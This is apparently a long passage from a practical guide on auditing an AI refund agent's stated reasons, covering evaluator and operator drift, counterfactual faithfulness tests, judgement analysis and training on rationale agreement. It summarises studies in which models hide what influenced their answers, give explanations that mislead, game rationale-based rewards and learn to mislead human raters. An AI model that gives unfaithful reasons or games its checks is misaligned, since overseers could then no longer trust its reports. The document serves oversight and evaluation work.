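A dated model name should be safer because it is supposed to refer to one fixed version. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a possible exception. With a dated version of GPT-4o as the evaluator, a measure of the coupling between evaluator and agent averaged 1.176 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper calls an unannounced update the only plausible explanation, but a software fault could also produce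 eight exact zeros, and this is a single case.

A shop that uses a hosted model as its scorer faces the same risk, because the old scorer may no longer exist when the shop wants to go back to it. The shop should keep a few hundred human-marked pairs of reasons and have the scorer mark them again each month. A second model can't replace the human marks, because model judges can agree with one another while moving away from human judgement, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns.

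The shop's own changes are easier to trace. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026), which tests updates to a personal assistant's instructions, notes that an update meant to encourage initiative or shorten reports can also change how the assistant interprets outsiders' requests. An instruction to "keep explanations brief" could lead the refund agent to leave the return window out of its stated reasons.

Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, measured how much an agent's instructions can affect its behaviour. The agent, at a simulated Hong Kong asset management firm, had to email quarterly updates to clients, and a manager pressed it six times to reach more people. The model, the records and the pressure were the same in each test. When the instructions listed the three conditions a recipient had to meet, the agent contacted ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs. When they said only that it helped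 with client communications and reporting, it did so in 13 of 15. (The abstract gives 2 of 15 instead of 4 of 15, a figure that seems to come from runs with three messages from the manager.)

The agent's behaviour also depended on the records. Under the same instructions, it ignored investor classification when given one set of client records and marketing consent when given another. A change in the cases can therefore expose a weakness that the agent always had but that the anchor cases may not reveal.

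Many agents also keep notes from earlier work. If the refund agent noted in March that several new customers had returned empty boxes, it may still judge new customers more harshly in June. The usual anchor run would not show this, because the agent receives the anchor cases without its notes. The shop should run those cases again with a copy of the agent's current notes. If match is 80% without the notes and 70% with them, the notes are the likely cause of the difference. The shop can test its instructions in the same way, by giving the current model the instructions from the first month.

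### How an operator's standards change

People often work out their standards while judging, so an operator's notes from the first weeks may reflect a different standard from later ones. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) calls this criteria drift. In the study, nine practitioners built automatic checks for a model that picked out well-known names from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing ones. Two had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing how often the model failed this, they wanted to require it only of most names.

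Later work describes similar changes. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), experts made their criteria more descriptive while reviewing a chatbot's answers and a model judge's scores. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) concludes that scoring tools should derive their criteria from cases rather than expect users to state them at the start. The shop could reduce early changes by having the operator judge 50 practice requests before the first month.

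Practice doesn't always improve judgement. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people evaluating chatbots became more familiar with the criteria over two rounds but not necessarily more accurate.

Some inconsistency is normal, and the amount varies from person to person. *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* (2024) had graders mark the same answers twice, about ten weeks apart. The instructor's agreement with their own earlier marks was 0.82 on a weighted kappa, while the interval for one undergraduate was 0.46 to 0.68. A repeat rate of 70% might therefore be normal for one operator but a sharp fall for another, so the shop needs its own operator's repeat rate from a period when nothing changed.

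*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) had 63 researchers rate one unchanged research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The ratings varied so much that one person's score would have to move by about 4.4 points on a ten-point scale to clearly show a change of opinion. For the same reason, the operator's test needs many repeated refund requests rather than one. The average rating rose by 0.44 points, with an interval from −0.12 to 1.01, which includes zero, so the study shows inconsistency more clearly than drift.

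An operator may also notice the same facts as before but pick a different one as the main reason. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's function, then repeat the task months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but gave the segments different labels. The study covers only one reader and an unusual task, but the shop can easily check for the same pattern. If the operator's full lists of reasons for the anchor cases are stable and only the main reason has changed, the operator has reordered the reasons rather than adopted new ones.

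### Attention and skill

An operator can become less careful without changing their standards. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing an AI agent wears down the abilities that oversight requires. It builds on Bainbridge's "irony of automation" (1983), in which an operator gets less practice as a system does more by itself, and becomes less prepared for the rare case that needs intervention.

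Dhanorkar and colleagues found that experienced developers assumed that a coding agent would do what its plan said, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites research that found airline pilots' fine-motor flying skills declined with flight-deck automation.

The evidence for inattention seems stronger than the evidence for a lasting loss of judgement. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper with no measurements of their own. One study they cite found reduced brain connectivity in people while they wrote essays with a language model, but that doesn't show they think less well afterwards. Flying by hand is also a very different skill from deciding whether a collar is worn. However, an operator can stop reading the courier's reports without having lost any skill.

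Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching whether review time falls while approvals stay constant, whether disagreement with the agent declines, and whether the reviewer still asks for more information when the stakes are high. A fall in review time is ambiguous on its own because practice also makes people faster. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) measures both time and consistency by having annotators label the same texts before and after their main work. If the refund operator's average falls from three minutes to one and the repeat rate stays at 85%, the operator has probably become faster through practice. If the repeat rate also falls to 70%, tiredness or boredom is more likely.

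Planted errors give more direct evidence. A team that already mixes decoy rationales into the endorsement step can give the operator a break or rotate the job after a run of missed decoys. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend regular work without AI help, which the blind judging step already provides. They warn that employers could use such records to rate staff. An operator who fears this may start making judgements that look good on the record.

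The repeat test can itself make the operator careless. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) cites Krippendorff's warning that people judging the same items again may get distracted or relax their standards when tired. An operator with six hours of old refund requests to judge again should spread the work over several days.

### When rising agreement is a bad sign

If rationale match had risen from 80% to 88% instead of falling, the agent might have learned to give better reasons, or the operator might have begun to adopt the agent's reasons. The blind step keeps the agent's answer to a request from influencing the operator's notes on that request, but the hundreds of earlier rationales the operator has read may still influence them. The two practitioners who relaxed their rule about proper nouns made this kind of shift within a single session.

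If agreement rose because the operator moved towards the agent, the shop has lost part of its check on the agent. An agent that puts too much weight on customer history will match an operator who now does the same. Mitchell and colleagues describe how this could get worse if developers train agents on approvals from people who no longer look closely.

Comparing the operator with a second one who knows the refund policy but doesn't work with the agent can reveal a change in the first operator's judgement. Both judge the same requests blind in month one and again in month six.

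| Same main reason (illustrative) | Month one | Month six |
|---|---|---|
| First operator and agent | 80% | 88% |
| Second operator and agent | 73% | 72% |
| First and second operators | 70% | 62% |

A change in the agent alone couldn't alter how often the two operators agree with each other. One of them must have changed, and it was probably the first, since the second matches the agent about as often as before. The shop can confirm this with the anchor cases. If the first operator's new reasons match the agent's old rationales more often than the first-month notes did, the operator's judgement has moved towards the agent's. The second operator must not read the agent's rationales between rounds, including any that staff have copied into guidelines.

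The same comparison can expose a false improvement after the shop corrects its agent. Zhang and colleagues tuned an AI system to researchers' first ratings, and its next ideas appeared better. The gain disappeared when they subtracted each person's change in rating for the unchanged idea. Similarly, if the shop's match rises by 6 points after a correction, but the operator's match with the agent's old rationales has also risen by 6, the correction may have achieved nothing. Both figures are noisy, so small differences between them mean little.

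### Changes that aren't drift

An agent's stated reasons should change when the policy does. If the shop shortens its return window from 30 days to 14, an agent that still cites the old deadline is wrong. To test for drift, the operator and the agent should both judge the anchor cases again under the policy that applied in the first month. The operator then judges the cases once more under the new policy, and those notes become the reference for later months.

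The scorer's instructions may need to change too, and the shop should check that the scorer follows them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the criterion for judging a response without changing the response, so the verdict should have reversed every time. It reversed in only 16.8% of pairs in one set and 32.2% in another. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, although the researchers checked them by hand. A scorer with this weakness could keep marking "within 30 days" as a match for months after the policy changed.

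Telling drift from a good argument is harder. The operator may come to think that frequent returns are a fair reason to refuse a late request, either because the agent's argument is sound or because they have read it so often. To find out which, the operator can write the reason as a general rule, without the agent's wording, and give it to the second operator and the shop's owner, who then try it on requests where it would change the decision, such as one from a first-time customer who is two days late. If they accept the rule and its consequences, the owner can add it to the policy. If the operator can't state the reason as a rule, or wouldn't want it applied to those requests, the change is probably drift.

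Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, and compare them to the law, which develops as new cases arrive. They also mention teachers who change a marking scheme partway through and then regrade the earlier papers. The shop should likewise regrade its anchor cases when its criteria change, so that it compares both months by one standard.

### Responding to a fall

The shop should first judge more requests from new accounts, where the match rate fell most. Month six had only 60 of these, so the 45% match rate has a margin of error of about 13 points. Judging another 100 would reduce it to about 8. If the mismatches suggest that the agent is refusing new customers for a bad reason, staff should decide those refusals until the shop knows more. *Recursive Governance*, the proposal for financial institutions, goes further by requiring an institution to suspend its agent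 when the provider releases a new model version, until the agent passes a fresh validation, with no exceptions for the riskier agents.

The two operators then discuss the disputed requests. *Interactive Explanations to Resolve Misalignments in Behaviour Support Agents* (Wolff, de Boer and colleagues, 2025) offers a useful way to organise this discussion. In its example, an agent recommends a run and the user objects that it is raining. The agent may not have known about the rain, may lack a rule about running in the rain, or may have the user's preferences wrong, and each problem needs a different correction. The proposed dialogue takes the user through the agent's reasoning until they find the faulty part. The paper doesn't test this dialogue with users, and the method relies on an agent that reasons from explicit rules. A language model asked why it refused a refund can only produce another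 stated rationale, so the operators should check the facts and the policy themselves.

| What the shop finds | What it corrects | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's reasons got worse | The agent's instructions, notes or model | Keep |
| The operator drifted or stopped paying attention | The operator's workload or training; someone judges the affected requests again | Keep |
| The mix of requests changed | Nothing in the agent, unless the policy is unclear for the new requests | Keep, with separate rates for each type |
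| The scorer changed | The scorer, which then marks the affected months again | Keep |
| The policy changed, or the owner accepted a better reason | The instructions and the scoring rules | Replace |

After correcting the agent, the shop should test it on new requests as well as the anchor cases, because an instruction written to fix errors on the anchors may fix little else. It should also record the date, the test results, the correction and who approved it, because a chart that climbs back to 80% doesn't show whether the agent's reasons improved or the shop adopted an easier standard.

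## Testing whether stated reasons predict the agent's actions

An agent that refuses refunds to new customers can still match its operator's reasons when one of them returns something late, by writing that the return window has closed. That reason doesn't help predict what the agent will do when a new customer returns something on time. Stated reasons help predict actions only if they are faithful, meaning that they reflect what produced the action. To test this, the operator has to change a request and see what the agent does, or try to predict the agent's decisions and count the errors.

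### Influences that models don't mention

Researchers often test faithfulness by planting a known influence and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues biased prompts, for example by attributing a suggested answer to an authority. The bias changed the models' answers, but their chains of thought didn't mention it. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to exam questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

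This account of both studies follows the summary in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Young ran a similar test on 12 open models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, then answered them again with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor believed this answer, and another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. If the model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted the hint as an influence. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the chain of thought relied on the hint. It found that the chain of thought did so in 69.7% of 10,276 cases, and the rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

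In a second method, Young counted a hint as acknowledged if the chain of thought contained a telling phrase, such as "the professor believes", and sent the remaining cases to three other models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
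| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap is probably large for the professor hint because models often mention the professor and then argue for the answer on other grounds. A refund agent could likewise list the account's age last among five reasons even though it decided the case. Young had no human labels to show which method was closer to the truth. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, compared with 39% in the 2025 study. The difference may come from more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement or an updated model.

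Some of the apparent unacknowledged influences may have been chance variation in the model's answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that a model can give different answers to the same input, so a single run is weak evidence about faithfulness. Young ran each version of a question once, with randomness set to a minimum. A model that was about equally likely to give either of two answers could still have given the hinted one by chance.

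An operator usually reads the agent's final text and not its chain of thought, and the final text may leave out reasons that the chain of thought includes. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for words connected with the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had given the hinted answer. The words appeared only in the chain of thought in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in none of its 819 final answers. But the prompt told the models to select an answer and didn't ask them to justify it, so a short reply had little room to mention the hint. An agent that has to give reasons may leave out less. The search terms also included ordinary words such as "source" and "evaluation", which a long chain of thought may contain for unrelated reasons.

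Even an incomplete chain of thought can be useful. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study by OpenAI, found that monitors detected misbehaviour better from the chain of thought than from actions alone. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that longer chains of thought were more informative. A shop whose supplier provides the chain of thought should therefore keep it with the rationale.

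The shop should be more careful with rationales that a separate model writes, since these can't have caused the action. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026), three language models explained the actions of an agent that adjusted electricity generation. When the agent had chosen wrongly, the models justified its choice 80–95% of the time. These rates come from only 20 wrong actions per model, and they are probably higher than a neutral prompt would give, because the prompt implied that the agent had been right.

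### Changing one fact at a time

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) say in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that planted hints may become less useful as models stop following them, though the open models in Young's test still followed between 20% and 45% of hints. An operator doesn't need to plant hints, because every refund request already contains facts that could influence the agent.

In a counterfactual test, the operator changes only the fact the rationale cites and checks whether the action changes. The operator then restores that fact and changes one the rationale doesn't cite. Suppose a customer with a new account returns headphones five days late, and the agent denies the refund because "the return window has closed". In one copy of the request, the headphones come back on time. In another, they are still late but the account is three years old. A third copy includes both changes.

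| Version of the request | Only the deadline matters | Only the account's age matters | Either is enough to deny | The agent denies only if both apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late, new account (original) | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| On time, new account | Approve | Deny | Deny | Approve |
| Late, established account | Deny | Approve | Deny | Approve |
| On time, established account | Approve | Approve | Approve | Approve |

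The rationale fully explains the decision only if the deadline alone matters. If only the account's age matters, the rationale is false. If either fact is enough for a refusal, the deadline is a real reason, but the agent has left out the other one. Changing just one fact then doesn't alter the decision, so an operator who skipped the last copy might wrongly conclude that neither fact matters.

The agent's answers vary, so the operator should run each version several times. Suppose the agent denies the original request in 19 of 20 runs, the on-time version in 17 and the version with the established account in 4 (these figures are again illustrative). Changing the account removed 15 refusals, while moving the date removed only two, which could easily be chance, so the account's age was the main cause of this refusal. The operator should also ask for a rationale in every run, since *From Plausible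 to Actionable* reports that asking a model for an explanation can change how well it answers.

A rationale can be faithful even if it leaves out a fact that affects the action. For example, an agent that approves a refund because the kettle arrived cracked may not mention that the customer also wrote on time. A late request might have been refused, but a rationale doesn't need to list every condition the request met. The omission matters when the operator would object to the agent using the missing fact, such as the account's age.

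The changed request also has to make sense. If the operator changes an account's age to three years but leaves it with no earlier orders, the agent may react to the contradiction. Mayne and colleagues found that artificial changes to breast cancer records produced medically inconsistent patients, so they compared real records that differed in at most two features. They also criticise tests that change only one thing because they can miss facts that matter in combination. The shop could search its files for pairs of nearly identical requests, though rare combinations may have no close match.

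Software can run most of this test, and the operator doesn't have to decide any cases. With 50 refusals, four versions of each and 20 runs per version, the agent makes 4,000 decisions. The operator can then report in how many of the 50 refusals changing the cited fact changed the decision. But the test covers only the facts that someone thought to change. Mismatches between the agent's and operator's reasons are a good source of facts to test. The shop can also ask the agent which change would have led it to approve the refund, then try that change.

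*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) applied consistency checks to explanations of this kind and others, and found that faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the dataset. A good result on medical questions is therefore little evidence that a shop's agent will explain its refund decisions faithfully.

### Predicting the agent from its explanations

A broader test is whether someone who reads the agent's explanations can predict its decisions on new requests. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Chen, Zhong and colleagues call this counterfactual simulatability. A reader sees a model's input, answer and explanation, then infers its answer to a different input or concludes that the explanation doesn't give enough information to do so. An explanation is precise if it leads to correct predictions, and general if it applies to many new inputs. "The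 return window has closed" is general because a reader can use it to guess what the agent will do with any late return, whereas "after considering all the circumstances" gives the reader no basis for a prediction.

*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives an example of a misleading explanation. A model correctly answers that dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals do. A reader would then expect it to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers that they don't, both answers are right, but the explanation has misled the reader. The test is easier to apply to refund decisions, which have only three possible outcomes, than to free text, because nobody can predict the exact words of a summary.

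A reader may also predict well without any explanation, especially if the agent approves most requests. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore has a predictor guess first without the explanation and then with it. Mayne and colleagues use the same comparison and divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

Normalised gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

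Suppose a colleague at the shop predicts 80 of 100 decisions correctly from the requests and earlier decisions alone, and 85 after reading the rationales. The normalised gain is (0.85 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 25%, so reading the rationales reduced the colleague's errors by a quarter. The gain is negative if the rationales make the predictions less accurate. For example, a colleague who read the new-account agent's rationales about the closed return window would wrongly expect it to approve on-time returns from new customers.

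Mayne and colleagues applied the measure to 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The models judged 7,000 pairs of similar cases, answering yes-or-no questions such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would leave. Five models, some of them also among the 18, predicted these judgements. Explanations improved prediction for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or a normalised gain of 11.0% to 36.5%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a two-round test with human readers as well as models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its findings as positive too.

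This is the best evidence that stated reasons carry information about later decisions, but most of the gain may not come from self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell only slightly, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3, so an outside model's explanation provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. The remaining gain was small but appeared in all five families, which suggests that models have some knowledge of how they decide.

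Explanations misled all five predictors in about 6% of cases for the best models and 15% for the worst. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, and explained that it would avoid taking active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. The principle would have looked sound to an operator, and only the second case showed that GPT-5.2 hadn't based its first choice on it.

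The gain also varied by subject, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas like this one to 42.8% on diabetes. Random variation in the models' answers limits the gain, but for the two models the researchers checked, perfectly predicting the usual answer would have given 77.8% and 91.0%, far above the roughly 35% they measured. Like refunds, the tasks involve a short list of facts and a simple decision. However, the models had no obvious reason to hide anything, and a few badly misleading rationales could still hurt the shop despite an average gain.

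### Inferring weights from decisions

Judgement analysis ignores stated reasons and works out from past decisions how much each fact mattered. The shop records the same facts for every request, and the operator and the agent each rate the case for a refund from 0 to 100. A linear regression then finds the weights that best reproduce each side's ratings. The operator's fitted rule might be:

Rating = 70 + 25 if damaged − 40 if late − 5 if the account is new

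A damaged item returned late by an established customer would score 70 + 25 − 40 = 55. If the agent's rule instead subtracts 5 for lateness and 40 for a new account, the agent and the operator weigh these factors differently, regardless of the reasons they give.

The lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, compares two such rules. *Represented but misread* (2026) gives the equation and cites work by Tucker from 1964. Usually one side is a person's judgement and the other is the truth. For the shop, the two sides are the operator and the agent:

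r = G·R1·R2 + C·√(1 − R1²)·√(1 − R2²)

- r is the correlation between the operator's and the agent's ratings.
- R1 is the correlation between the operator's ratings and those that the operator's fitted rule gives. It is high if the operator consistently follows a rule of this kind.
- R2 is the same figure for the agent.
- G is the correlation between the ratings that the two fitted rules give.
- C is the correlation between what the two rules leave unexplained. It is high if both sides respond to something the rules don't include.

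Suppose R1 and R2 are both 0.9 and C is 0.1. The last term of the equation is then 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.019. If G is 0.95, r is 0.95 × 0.81 + 0.019 = 0.79. If G is 0.75, r is 0.75 × 0.81 + 0.019 = 0.63. Even identical rules (G = 1) would give only 0.83, because neither side follows its rule perfectly.

A fall in r from 0.79 to 0.63 could also occur with G still at 0.95 if the agent became less consistent and R2 dropped to 0.7. The equation distinguishes these cases, which need different remedies. A less consistent agent may need clearer instructions or less randomness, while a lower G points to a change in the rule itself or in the mix of requests.

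The earlier promotion example, in which the operator used the deadline and the agent used the account's age, shows how much G can depend on the mix of cases. If "deny" counts as 1 and "approve" as 0, and both follow their rules exactly, G is 0.80 on the 100 past cases and 0.26 on the 100 cases during the promotion. The shop should therefore compare the weights as well as G. But only five of the past cases involved a late request or a new account without the other, so a few odd decisions could have made the weights badly wrong. Made-up requests in which the facts vary independently would give much better estimates.

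Judgement analysis needs many varied decisions and a complete list of the relevant facts. If some facts matter only in combination, such as when damage justifies a refund only within the return window, the rule fits poorly unless the shop adds that combination to it. A rule can also fit the noise in the requests used to estimate it. *Represented but misread* therefore fits the rules on some cases and tests them on others.

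The method can expose influences that an operator wouldn't guess. *Represented but misread* applied it to models judging whether reviews were deceptive. After their later training, all the models treated long, detailed reviews as truthful, although length had almost no correlation with truthfulness (0.03). The models also didn't use the most useful single clue, the number of first-person pronouns.

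Fitted weights can be stable enough to monitor. *JudgeProfile* (2026) fitted weights to the overall judgements that several language models made when comparing texts. Weights from one half of a model's decisions closely matched those from the other half, with a corrected reliability of 0.91 to 0.99, while the average correlation between different models was only 0.61. A clear change in the refund agent's weights would therefore deserve attention, although *JudgeProfile* notes that such weights describe a model's behaviour, not its internal processes.

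Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, used a related method to compare language models with organisations. They fitted weights to 1,000 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial, and to ten models' decisions on the same cases. The similarity between each model's weights and the court's, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (the same pattern), ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini. Describing the court's weights to GPT-5.4-nano raised its similarity by 0.91, so a written account of how an organisation decides can greatly change how a model decides.

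In the court cases, models with more similar weights also matched the court's decisions more often (a correlation of 0.85), so checking outcomes would have found most of the difference. But on a German bank's old credit decisions, one model approved 5.5% of applicants and another 68%, yet they matched the bank 52.5% and 48.3% of the time. Weller and Barkett take this as evidence that models with similar accuracy can follow different policies. However, half of these applicants were good risks and half were bad, so both models were about as accurate as guessing. The finding doesn't establish that two accurate models would differ as much.

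The credit decisions also show two limits of the method. After receiving feedback on its decisions, one model approved 99.5% of applicants, so there was almost no variation to estimate its weights from. The bank had given weight to applicants' sex, marital status and foreign-worker status, so a model that matched the bank's weights perfectly could have reproduced its discrimination. An operator's fitted rule may contain similar discriminatory weights that never appear in the operator's notes.

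The most direct way to check the agent's stated reasons is to compare how often it cites each factor with how much weight that factor has in its decisions. If it cites the deadline in 60% of its refusals and the account's age in 5%, but the account's age has the larger weight, the shop should run the counterfactual test on those refusals.

### A change that appeared only with reasoning switched off

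All of these tests measure the agent as the shop runs it. A setting that seems unrelated to the agent's reasons can change the result, as Kaplan found in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. He further trained two open models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that contained subtly harmful advice. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no separate reasoning phase. He kept the number of questions and the amount of training the same, and compared each model with a version trained only on correct advice.

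One set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, tested the model for self-interest. An answer counted as aligned if the model declined resources, access or autonomy beyond what its task required. Other questions tested whether the model would accept being stopped or modified, and whether it would refuse harmful requests. Another language model classified the answers, and its classifications matched the reviewers' on 96% of the answers that took a clear position. The table gives the percentage-point change in aligned answers on self-interest.

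| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed unaffected until harmful answers made up 90% of its training. At 75%, the measurement ruled out a change of more than about 3 points. When Kaplan switched off reasoning in the same model, aligned answers fell by 30 points. On new medical questions, the model gave harmful advice 2% of the time with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

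Kaplan also checked whether the model reasoned its way to a bad answer and then wrote a good one. At a 75% harmful share, its reasoning was aligned in 94.8% of cases and its answers in 95.1%. Only 6 of 349 replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer. At a 100% share, the opposite mismatch was more common, with 22 of 335 replies combining aligned reasoning with a misaligned answer. This check was exploratory and covered only the end of each chain of thought, and Kaplan had validated the classifier on answers, not on reasoning.

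A little reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate run at the 75% share, the fall was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points after 256 tokens of it (a few sentences), even though Kaplan usually cut the model off before it had finished. Meaningless filler of the same length, such as a row of dots, also seemed to hide some of the change. The fall was 15 points with filler and 23 without it, but this difference is uncertain. The content of the reasoning seems to matter, but may not explain the whole effect.

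Kaplan offers several explanations, which could all be partly true. The harmful examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason. Reasoning may also restore some of the effect of the model's original safety training. Finally, reasoning made nearly every answer aligned, which made differences harder to detect, though Kaplan argues this can't explain a gap of 30 points.

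The study tested only two small models that Kaplan deliberately changed, mostly with one training run for each harmful share. The questions looked like test questions, and in the main experiments he discarded replies that ran out of space while reasoning, which may have hidden part of the change. He also compared some versions on different servers, which could shift results by up to 3 points. Nobody knows whether larger models or ordinary updates behave the same way. The study also examined chains of thought, not rationales written for an operator.

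If the same thing happened to the refund agent, comparing reasons wouldn't reveal it. The agent's decisions and reasoning would both look right, and the reasoning could be the real basis for the decisions. Problems would start when the shop or its supplier shortened the reasoning to save money, or when a long request used up the space for it. A match rate of 80% therefore applies only to the reasoning setting the shop used when it measured the rate.

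The shop should record the agent's reasoning setting with each month's results and rerun the anchor cases before changing it. If the supplier allows it, the shop should also run them occasionally with reasoning off or at its lowest level, and compare both the decisions and the rationales. Without reasoning, the agent might refuse a return because the customer is new, then write that the return was late, so the counterfactual test is worth repeating at that setting too.

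## What happens when agents are trained on rationale agreement

Anyone who measures rationale agreement will soon want to raise it. They could train the agent on the operator's notes, add some of those notes to the agent's instructions, or try several versions of the agent and keep the highest-scoring one. Any of these might improve the agent's judgement, or it might only raise the score. The second outcome would be an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people turn it into a target.

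Selection can inflate a score even if no version of the agent is better than the others. Suppose the shop tries ten versions of the instructions, each on its own random sample of 180 requests, and the true rationale match is 80% for all ten. (The shop's figures are illustrative, as before.) On average, the best of the ten will score about 85% by chance. If the shop then tests that version on new requests, its rationale match will probably fall back to about 80%.

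Training an agent on rationale agreement, or instructing it to "give the reasons our operator would give", can raise its agreement score without changing its decisions. For example, an agent's rationales may change overnight while it decides refunds exactly as before, and the higher score will persist on new requests.

### Two agents with the same score

In the promotion example, the operator denies a refund if the return window has closed. A rule based on the account's age gives the same decision on 95 of 100 past cases but on only 60 of 100 cases during the promotion. Suppose the operator always gives the timing of the return as the only reason, and an agent's reason scores 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't. The table shows the total reward three possible agents would earn.

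| How the agent decides | Reason it gives | Outcome reward, past cases | Reasons reward, past cases | Both multiplied, past cases | Both multiplied, promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the deadline | Timing | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| By the account's age | Timing | 95 | 100 | 95 | 60 |
| By the account's age | Account's age | 95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both agents that cite timing have a rationale match of 100%, because match covers only the requests on which the agent and the operator make the same decision. One agent decides by the deadline, as the operator does, while the other has only learned to cite it. The counterfactual test can distinguish them. If the operator changes only the account's age, the first agent's decision stays the same, but the second's may change.

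These two agents also earn the same reward when it depends only on their reasons. But in five past cases, the agent that decides by the account's age makes a decision that contradicts its rationale. For example, it refuses a new customer and writes that the item came back on time.

Wang and colleagues saw this kind of failure when they rewarded a judge model only for how well its reasons matched the experts'. The model began to give verdicts inconsistent with its own reasoning. They describe this arm briefly and give no figures, so the size of the problem is unclear. They then multiplied the reward for reasons by the reward for the verdict, which produced the combined arm described earlier.

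Multiplying the decision score by the rationale score removes the reward for good reasons attached to a wrong decision. But an agent can still be rewarded for reasons that didn't lead to its decision. An agent that decides by the account's age and admits it could gain 95 points on the past cases by changing only what it writes, and 5 more by also changing how it decides. On the promotion cases, changing how it decides would gain it 40 points. A shop that trains on the combined reward should therefore include many requests on which the plausible rules lead to different decisions.

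Training an agent to write the right reason may also lead it to use that reason. For example, an agent that has to work out whether a return was late may well start to use that fact in its decisions. Wang and colleagues also required their models to list their reasons before giving the verdict, which could help connect the two. But the reward doesn't measure whether the agent's decisions depend on the reasons it writes.

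The combined reward can also favour long lists of reasons, because it scores them by average precision, which doesn't fall when an agent adds unmatched reasons after its last match. In the kettle example, the agent's five reasons had an average precision of 0.56. If it added a sixth that matched the operator's note about the courier, the score would rise to (1 + 2/3 + 3/6) / 3 = 0.72. If the sixth matched nothing, the score would stay at 0.56. Wang and colleagues limited the number of reasons when they measured models but not when they trained them, so reasons beyond the limit could not have raised the measured scores.

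Multiplying the scores for decision and reason agreement also does not correct the operator's mistakes. If the operator denies refunds for a bad reason, an agent that copies both the decision and the reason earns full reward.

### Training on approval

Endorsement is a riskier target than match, because an agent can raise its endorsement rate just by becoming more persuasive.

The most direct evidence comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way to train language models. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and further training makes the first model more likely to write answers with high predicted ratings.

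The study used two tasks. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers trained two versions of the reward on human ratings, one using ratings of arguments like these and the other using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. In the other task, a model of the same size wrote short programs. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for the problem. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked programs with a few simple tests.

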